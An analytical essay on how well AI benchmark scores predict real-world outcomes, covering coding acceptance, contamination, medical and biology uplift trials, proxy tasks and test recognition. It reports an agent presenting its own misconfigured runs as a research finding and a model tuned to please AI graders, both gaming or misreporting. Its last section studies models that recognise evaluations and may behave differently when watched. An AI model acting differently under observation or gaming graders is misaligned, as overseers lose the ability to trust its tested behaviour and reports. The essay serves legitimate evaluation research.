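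METR's results give some reason to doubt that the relation is this stable. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 issues, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. These scores are almost equal, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. Claude Opus 4 passed on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of its additional passes had poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5's advantage over Opus 4 was mostly in code quality, which the tests barely measure.

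The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance appeared to rise faster than the score. The results from these five models are consistent with either a growing gap or a constant one.

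A company can test whether a correction works for a new model without having people review all of its output. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a procedure for scores that come from a cheap automatic judge, and the same reasoning applies to unit tests. They first collect expensive judgements on a sample of one system's work. From these they fit a function $f(V,Z)$ that predicts the expensive outcome $Y$ from the cheap score $V$ and recorded features $Z$, such as the length of an answer. The function is safe to use for the average outcome of a new system $(m',h')$ if

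$$E[\,Y - f(V,Z) \mid do(m',h')\,] = 0 .$$

This is the *mean transport* condition. It requires the prediction error $Y - f(V,Z)$ to average zero over the new system's work.

Suppose a firm calibrates on Model C and finds that its maintainers accept half of the changes that pass the tests and none that fail. The firm then considers two newer models, D and E, and has maintainers review 100 changes from each. With invented numbers, the results are:

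| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that pass the tests | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Acceptances predicted from C | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Actual acceptances | 25 | 31 | 21 |
| Average error per change | 0 | +0.01 | −0.14 |

Model E has the best test score and the worst acceptance rate. Its average error of −0.14 is about 3.6 standard errors from zero, so the firm should not apply C's correction to it. Landesberg and Narayan would either recalibrate on E's own work or decline to report a success rate. Model D passes the check, but the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the check could have missed a moderate error. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 expensive judgements for each system. In this example, the margin would be about 11 points with 50 judgements and 5 points with 200.

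Landesberg and Narayan distinguish a failure of transport from a change in the tasks. All three models in the example could have worked on the same issues. The correction fails because E writes a different kind of code, whose particular faults the tests don't detect, so reweighting the tasks would not help.

Mean transport is a weaker condition than S-admissibility because it concerns only the average. The corrected estimates might be too high for D's large changes and too low for its small ones, with the errors cancelling in the average. A model could then pass the check and still give an inaccurate forecast for a project that mostly needs large changes. To find such errors, an analyst can compute the average separately for different ranges of the score.

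Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 supplied the expensive judgements, and a small model supplied the cheap scores at about a sixteenth of the cost. They calibrated on a version of Llama 3.3. The correction passed the check for an identical copy, the same model with different instructions, and a larger Llama model. It failed for a system instructed to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 0.065.

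These results show that the check can detect a large failure. They are less informative about human approval, because the expensive judge in the main test was a language model. The three systems that passed were also closely related to the one used for calibration, while a company comparing GPT-5 with Claude would need the calibration to hold across systems that differ more.

The calibration sample also needs a realistic share of good work. In an experiment on pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan cut the share of pairs in which the first answer was better from about half to 30%, and their estimates were then off by 14 points. A correction based on the judge's error rates, from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, was off by less than one point, but it is much less precise when the shares match.

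### Memorised fixes and training against the tests

SWE-bench's issues and the human fixes for them are on public websites that model developers use as training data. A model may therefore have been trained on the answers, a problem known as *contamination*. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around Django 4.1.

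OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. Each model reproduced details of some tasks, including parts of the original fixes. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number and a request for the text. This shows that all three had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points that added to their scores.

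Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. A competent programmer who has never seen the fix can't guess the name `edit_only`, so passing the test that requires it is partly evidence that a model remembers the fix. OpenAI's audit found faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Some gains near the top could therefore come from better recall, without any increase in the share of work a maintainer would accept.

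In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It concluded that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, as a temporary replacement.

New tasks solve only part of the problem, because developers often train models with rewards from automatic checks. A model can therefore get better at passing tests in general without having seen any particular one. METR warned in its August study that such training could improve whatever is easy to check faster than qualities such as good documentation. Keeping tests secret does not prevent this, because private tests reward the same narrow behaviour as public ones.

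The concern also applies to AI judges, which can assess style as well as function. In November 2026, the commentator Mowshowitz described GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is only one user's impression, but if training moves a model's output towards a grader's preferences, a correction fitted to earlier models will overestimate the new one, as it did for Model E. The firm would then need new human decisions after each major release.

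### Evidence on newer models

METR's maintainers reviewed no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may well write code that they would accept more often. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested later models on other kinds of work. They gave the models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the output on every task.

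A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely produce work that is acceptable without human repair. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need to meet each one 93% of the time. Real faults tend to occur together, so perfect results are somewhat more common than this calculation implies. Even so, a modest rise in quality could lead to a sudden rise in the number of tasks that need no repair.

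The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues had removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing tasks that models can already do makes the score a poor guide to the share of all Epoch's work that AI could take over.

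*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results for six models in November. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of combined benchmark scores. The highest general scores therefore did not guarantee acceptable work at this one organisation.

Agents still match professionals on few freelance projects, but the share has risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and people compare the results with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. The newer agents also had better harnesses, which may account for some of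 the gain.

Records of merged code measure acceptance directly, but they describe people working with AI. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 merged pull requests from the public code of OpenAI's Codex, focusing on 41 core contributors. Three language models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, contributors produced more than 24 hours of work by this estimate on 2% of their working days. A year later, the figure was 8%.

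No engineer could do that much in a day unaided, so the increase is consistent with a growing benefit from AI, but it doesn't measure the size of that benefit. The 2% is only two of 101 working days, and for a typical change the highest of the three time estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something else, so Epoch treats the estimated hours as an upper bound on the time saved. The data exclude changes the project rejected.

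The same caution applies to METR's 2025 randomised trial on productivity, which found that experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. At the time, the best models could already resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR thinks the maintainers' reviews make the slowdown slightly less surprising, since developers have to find and fix the problems that the tests miss.

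Two later estimates, neither from a randomised trial, are more favourable to AI. A February 2026 study in METR's *Notes* used 5,305 transcripts of its staff's work with Claude Code to set an upper bound on productivity gains. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa considered Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents had plausibly more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

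## Medical advice and laboratory biology: trials with people using AI

The effect of a coding agent depends on the person using it as well as on the code, because a programmer who checks the code may repair it or waste an hour on it. Likewise, a chatbot's effect on a patient who asks about a headache depends on how the patient uses the answer. In the evaluation diagram, this human use, $D$, has the same role as cholesterol in the drug trial, so predicting the effect in deployment requires data on how people there use a given output, $P^*(d \mid o,z)$. Tests of the model alone can't provide this data, however many are run.

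People also choose what to tell the model. A benchmark supplies a complete description of each case, while a patient may leave things out. Adding what a person types, $q$, to the earlier formula for human use gives

$$E^*[Y \mid do(m,h)] = \sum_{z,q,o,d} E[Y \mid o,d,z]\; P^*(d \mid q,o,z)\; P(o \mid do(m,h),q)\; P^*(q \mid z)\; P^*(z).$$

This formula treats a whole conversation as one question and one reply. Like the earlier formula, it assumes that no hidden factor, such as medical knowledge, affects both use and outcome. Testing the model alone measures only $P(o \mid do(m,h),q)$, and only for the questions the evaluator thought to ask.

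Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names the right illness for 95% of complete descriptions and 55% of incomplete ones, and that half of patients give an incomplete description. Its replies are then right 75% of the time. If patients accept a right answer 60% of the time, and work out the illness themselves after 10% of the wrong answers, their success rate is

$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.475 .$$

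The model would score 95% on a benchmark with complete descriptions. With no change to the model, the patients' own rate would rise to 57.5% if they all described their symptoms fully, or to 70% if they instead accepted nine in ten of the model's right answers.

### Members of the public with medical scenarios

A large trial at Oxford measured this gap. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios from a set of ten. Each had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

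| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure, and they did significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

The conversations went wrong both before and after the model's reply. In about half of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message left out relevant information. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in nearly all cases when it had the full scenario, but in only about two-thirds of its conversations with participants. Only about a third of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, so the drop after the reply was roughly as large as the drop before it. The models often suggested several conditions, and participants had to choose between them without knowing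 which were likely. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people who described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage got opposite advice about whether to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues also ran two tests without human participants, and neither would have predicted these failures. The models scored well on medical exam questions about the same conditions. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. Simulated patients produce a $q$ and a $d$, but the distribution differs from that of real users.

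The participants imagined an illness from a written description. Someone actually in pain can answer a follow-up question about where it hurts, but may be too frightened to write clearly. The trial is strong evidence that a model's exam score does little to predict how well the public will do with it, and weaker evidence about the exact success rate among sick people.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions, each before and after seeing a model's answer. The physicians did not learn from their invitations that some of the answers or citations were wrong. Seeing the model's answers made them more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

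The average benefit in such a study depends on what share of the AI's answers are wrong. Suppose that doctors are right 70% of the time unaided, 90% after seeing a right answer and 40% after seeing a wrong one. With a model that is right on 86% of cases, the doctors are right on 83%. With a model that is right on half, they are right on 65%, which is worse than they do unaided. An analyst can use the same calculation to estimate the benefit of a new model if doctors react to its right and wrong answers as they did to the old model's. This is less likely if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot.

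### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could help people with little training make dangerous pathogens, and models do very well on tests of the relevant knowledge. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own fields.

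To find out whether such knowledge helps beginners in practice, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial for the research organisation Active Site. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave 77 access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks with harmless materials and no human guidance.

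Together, the tasks model the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial's primary outcome was completing the three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
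| Preliminary measuring task | 77.6% | 81.8% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a p-value of 0.059 from a one-sided test, which can only detect a benefit from AI. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the cell-culture rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But that analysis drops people after randomisation, and the researchers didn't adjust for testing several outcomes.

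Other measures also suggest some benefit. The group with models completed cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached each step except the last one in molecular cloning. After seeing the data, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks combined. It estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). So AI probably helped a little, though it may have helped more with starting tasks than with finishing them.

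The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on the primary outcome, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success.

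The result is more surprising when the effect is measured in percentage points than when it is measured as a ratio. The forecasters expected a gain of 15 points, but the trial's interval stops at 6.9, which excludes a gain that large at this low level of success. They also expected success to multiply by 2.25, which the trial doesn't exclude, because the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

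### A pilot with ChatGPT o1

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, much smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. The researchers randomly divided ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, and one also had ChatGPT o1. Everyone tried the same harmless three-day procedure. Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

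If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The control group's total is unclear, because one more person succeeded, which should make two, but the paper reports three. Experts also briefly helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates do not show how people would perform without that help.

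The pilot is more informative about how people used the model. In preliminary tests, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. Most found it distracting and went back to text. It also often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. With o1 this problem seemed to disappear, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues think studies of this kind should concentrate on how AI helps, because such studies will usually be too small to measure how much it helps.

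### Larger gains on a screen

Novices gained much more from AI in an experiment done entirely on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with no specialist biology background on eight sets of difficult questions and coding tasks. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", and Chan and colleagues repeat the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4.

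On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. With models, the novices beat the experts on three of the four sets that have expert scores. The comparison somewhat favours the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Ten people answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without a model, so their personal habits may have influenced the results.

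The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the models alone scored 60.5%, while novices using them scored 42.2%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The participants could consult several models and search the web, which may have helped them on that exam. A model's score alone is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on what people can do with it.

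In the one set where models gave no benefit, novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, so people without AI did not have to find it. Uplift depends on what the comparison group already has, so giving that group a leaflet, a textbook or a helpful colleague can reduce uplift without making anyone less capable.

The ratio of 3.4 on screen is much larger than the estimate of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task, although their uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. Both studies used models from about the same time, so better models can't explain the difference. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing such estimates directly, because the studies measure different kinds of work. They are right if the aim is to estimate how much AI helps with biology in general. But anyone who uses an on-screen test as a proxy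 for laboratory work already assumes that the two are comparable, and these results are evidence against that assumption.

### Why the models didn't help more in the laboratory

The Active Site participants who had models sent them 23 prompts a day on average. Yet both they and the participants without models named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without them increasingly thought models would have helped.

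Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that benchmarks don't test what beginners need. Experts write the questions in technical language, and they are better than beginners at recognising wrong answers and asking follow-up questions. Much laboratory skill is also *tacit knowledge*, which is hard to put into words, and a video may teach it better than text. The other explanation is that participants didn't make full use of the models. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded a picture for analysis.

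People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. This evidence is weak because the interval for the effect of heavier use runs from a 29% reduction in the odds of success to a 173% increase. People who were struggling may also have used the models more, which would hide a real benefit.

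The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND later examined the conversations. Their account, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This is consistent with the trial's molecular cloning results, in which people with access to models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group but requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

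The three explanations concern what the novices asked ($q$ in the formula at the start of this section), what the models replied ($o$), and what the novices could do with the reply ($d$). A more accurate later model would remove the problem if it was mainly wrong advice, but would change little if the novices couldn't carry out good advice.

Experts disagree about how strong a barrier tacit knowledge is. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on long laboratory experience to argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group succeeded using only the internet. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three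 core tasks in eight weeks, even with the materials and equipment provided.

### A null result has to be carried over too

A developer that cites the Active Site trial as evidence that its new model is safe needs the same kinds of assumption as one that relies on a high benchmark score. The trial's source is a group of novices who had mid-2025 models, eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, and changing any of these conditions creates a new target.

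The models have changed most. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks of the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than mid-2025 models, recommending correct choices where the earlier models had recommended wrong ones. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis concluding that current frontier models can guide a user accurately through a complete workflow. Both findings remove a reason why the novices in the trial failed, but they don't show that a novice would succeed with newer models.

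We would probably overestimate the benefit of a newer model if we predicted it by comparing participants who received good advice with those who received bad advice, then assuming that everyone would get good advice. Access to a model was randomised, but the clarity of participants' questions was not, and people who ask clear questions may also be better at laboratory work. Comparing tutored with untutored pupils has the same fault.

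In medical research too, the studies that observe people most rigorously tend to test models that many users have already replaced. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) finds that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, while the median preprint tested one released three months earlier. GPT-4o, the best-known model in the Oxford trial, was nearly two years old when Nature Medicine published the results.

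Users can also differ between the trial and deployment. The novices had four hours of training and could use the models only during sessions. A more determined person could practise for months, and someone who has taken a university biology course may know enough to notice a wrong answer. Chan and colleagues suggest that such people could benefit more than complete beginners, while established experts would mostly gain speed. The trial found no sign that prior experience with biology or language models changed the effect on cell culture, but all its participants were beginners or close to it.

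Longer projects could either increase or reduce the effect. Small advantages accumulate over many steps. Raising a person's success rate on each of ten independent steps from 80% to 85% raises the chance of completing them all from 10.7% to 19.7%. More time would also have let participants who were partway through finish, and more of those participants had access to models than did not. But a real project would include obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the trial left out, and a single step that AI can't help with may stop everyone.

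An ordinary user might get less help than the trial's participants did, because the models in the trial ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. In the on-screen study, though, 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards.

For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A few evaluations have followed, but they don't fill the gap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. Plans written with Beam scored lower. This comparison shows which of the two models helps more under a particular marking scheme, but not how much either helps compared with no AI. Nobody carried out the plans, and Reflection says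 the exercise leaves out laboratory skill, troubleshooting and access to materials. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Validating a proxy task by its similarity to others

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so any trial of this kind has to use a *proxy task*, a safe or cheap substitute for the task of interest. To check whether a proxy is good enough, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* measuring how well uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. They would rely on a proxy only if tasks as similar to each other as the proxy is to the real task have predicted each other well.

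They define uplift as a ratio, $U$, of people's performance with AI to their performance without it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts rate every task on 18 features. These cover the reasoning and knowledge it needs, the resources it takes, and risks such as how easily others could detect it. The ratings for task $i$ form a list of numbers, $v_i$.
2. A formula combines the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score, $S$, with a weight for each feature.
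3. Researchers measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and calculate the correlation between proxies and targets.
4. They fit a curve that gives the probability that a proxy is valid, meaning that its correlation with the target reaches a set minimum:

$$P(\text{valid} \mid S) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_0 - \beta_1 S}} .$$

In an illustrative example from Vaccaro and colleagues, a safe protein-design task stands in for planning how to acquire dangerous materials. The two tasks have a similarity of 0.78, which gives an 88% probability that the proxy is valid. But Vaccaro and colleagues chose the values $\beta_0 = 0.75$ and $\beta_1 = 1.59$ themselves instead of fitting them to data, and with those values even a proxy with zero similarity would have a 68% chance of being valid. The 88% is therefore not evidence that the proxy is valid.

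The similarity formula also needs repair. It is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, v_{ik}\, v_{jk}}{\left(\sum_k w_k v_{ik}\right)\left(\sum_k w_k v_{jk}\right)},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of feature $k$. Doubling all the weights doubles the top but multiplies the bottom by four, so it halves the similarity even though no feature has become more important. With the paper's ratings and a weight of 1 for every feature, $S$ is 0.06. With a weight of 1/18 for every feature, it is 1.08. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists of ratings, as the standard cosine similarity does, would solve this and give 0.90.

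The main text and the appendix give different thresholds for how strong the correlation must be. The main text suggests requiring an $R^2$ above 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The appendix recommends a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of only 0.06. Both thresholds are low. Compared with predicting uplift on the target without the proxy, using uplift on the proxy reduces the typical error by 13% if the correlation is 0.5 and by 3% if it is 0.25.

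Checking even these modest standards would take a lot of data. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 pairs of uplift measurements, and detecting one of 0.25 takes about 123. Each pair requires two trials with human participants, and the Active Site trial took eight weeks and 153 people. Estimating the correlation between one proxy and one target would require repeating both tasks with many different models, since a correlation can't be calculated from a single pair of results.

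Vaccaro and colleagues' table of earlier studies hints at how such a test might turn out. In trials by Anthropic, people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons had an uplift ratio of 2.5 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.5 with Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a second task, reconstructing a virus, the ratios were 1.82 and 1.32. Opus 4 had the higher ratio on both tasks, but the size of the uplift differed between them. An earlier planning study, from Sonnet 3.7's safety report, found a ratio of 2.1. Sonnet 3.7's two planning results (2.1 and 1.5) therefore differ by more than its results on the two tasks in the later trials (1.5 and 1.32). With that much variation between repeated studies, even an excellent proxy might show a weak correlation.

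Even if uplift on the proxy task correlated perfectly with uplift on the dangerous task, we could not infer the level of uplift on the dangerous task from the correlation alone. Similarly, scores on code can predict how models rank on spreadsheets but not their success rates. If uplift on the dangerous task were always three times as large as on the proxy, the proxy's result would badly understate the danger.

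The ratio $U$ depends on how hard the proxy task is. In the Active Site trial, 55.3% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, so even if everyone with a model had succeeded, $U$ would have been only 1.8. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that matters for safety, which this task could not have shown. When nobody succeeds without AI, $U$ becomes infinite, and they propose treating this as a sign of a new capability. But in a small study, the whole control group can fail by chance. If 10% of people could do a task unaided, there would be a 59% chance that none of five control participants succeeded.

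Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting newer models' uplift from their benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials. This would save time, but it would rely on people continuing to use models in the same way. If users learn to give fuller descriptions or to check answers against a second model, the same benchmark score will correspond to a different uplift.

The basic idea is still better than choosing a proxy just because it looks relevant. Researchers could begin with harmless tasks and run trials with several models, for instance by having participants write a plan for a procedure before they carry it out. That would show whether uplift in written plans, which developers often measure, predicts uplift in the laboratory, which they rarely measure. It could not show that the relation extends to a dangerous task with features that no safe task shares, because the trials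 would provide no data on those features.

Even with a valid proxy, the size of the risk would still have to be judged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future repeat of the Active Site trial found that AI increased success fivefold. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

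## Tests that models recognise as tests

An AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test, just as people can behave differently when they take part in a medical trial. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. The sixth of the seven assumptions behind a benchmark score is that this recognition does not affect the model's output. If the assumption fails, a safety test measures only how the model behaves when it recognises the test.

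### Why reweighting the tasks doesn't help

In the evaluation diagram, reweighting by the task features $Z$ leaves open the path $S \rightarrow R \rightarrow O \rightarrow Y$, which runs through the model's reading of its situation, $R$. To block it, an analyst would have to hold $R$ itself fixed, but nobody can observe $R$. Evaluators can only observe what the model writes about its situation, either in its answer or in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. These statements are a proxy for $R$, as language skill was for age in the New York example. Suppose that a test of one model gives these results, with invented numbers:

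| How the model reads the run | Share of test runs | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| As a test, and says so | 30% | 2% |
| As a test, without saying so | 30% | 2% |
| As real work | 40% | 10% |

The model misbehaves in 5.2% of test runs and 10% of deployment runs, where it never suspects a test. An evaluator who discards the test runs with stated suspicion gets a rate of 6.6%, which is still about a third too low because the model suspects a test without saying so in three out of seven of the remaining runs.

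Averaging over more varied contexts doesn't solve the problem. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Evaluation Differential* that a score pooled over test-like contexts and contexts that resemble deployment can't reveal the gap in a model's behaviour between them. With equal numbers of each, a model that misbehaves in every test-like context and never in the others scores 50%, and so does a model that misbehaves half the time in both. An evaluator has to score the two kinds of context separately to tell these models apart.

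### How often models recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. A model can consider this possibility and dismiss it, so the 96% doesn't measure how often it believed it was being tested. UK AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

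Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it measures something narrower. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript. A judge then scores, from 1 to 10, how far the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

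Internal signs that a model recognises a test can appear even when its output doesn't mention one. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work at Anthropic that found these signs in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of a destructive-coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, about 9% of transcripts contained an explicit suspicion of being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that internal recognition is much more common than stated recognition. That is plausible, but the figures come from different tests, so they don't measure the difference.

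A fall in stated awareness is hard to interpret. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found stated awareness of alignment evaluations in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise tests less often, or it may write this down less often when it does.

How often models are recorded as recognising a test also depends on access to their reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gave four models simulated research tasks inside an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting and in 26.5% when it didn't. For a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

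Another way to measure awareness is to show a model conversations and ask which came from tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 conversations and 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714. Guessing would give 0.5, and people scored 0.819 in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

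Some of these models were recognising the format of a benchmark, not its purpose. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. On these prompts, the best AUROC was 0.622, and the instruction-trained 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508. The results show that a detection score can measure sensitivity to format. These models are small, so the results are weak evidence of how well Mythos 5.2 can recognise a test.

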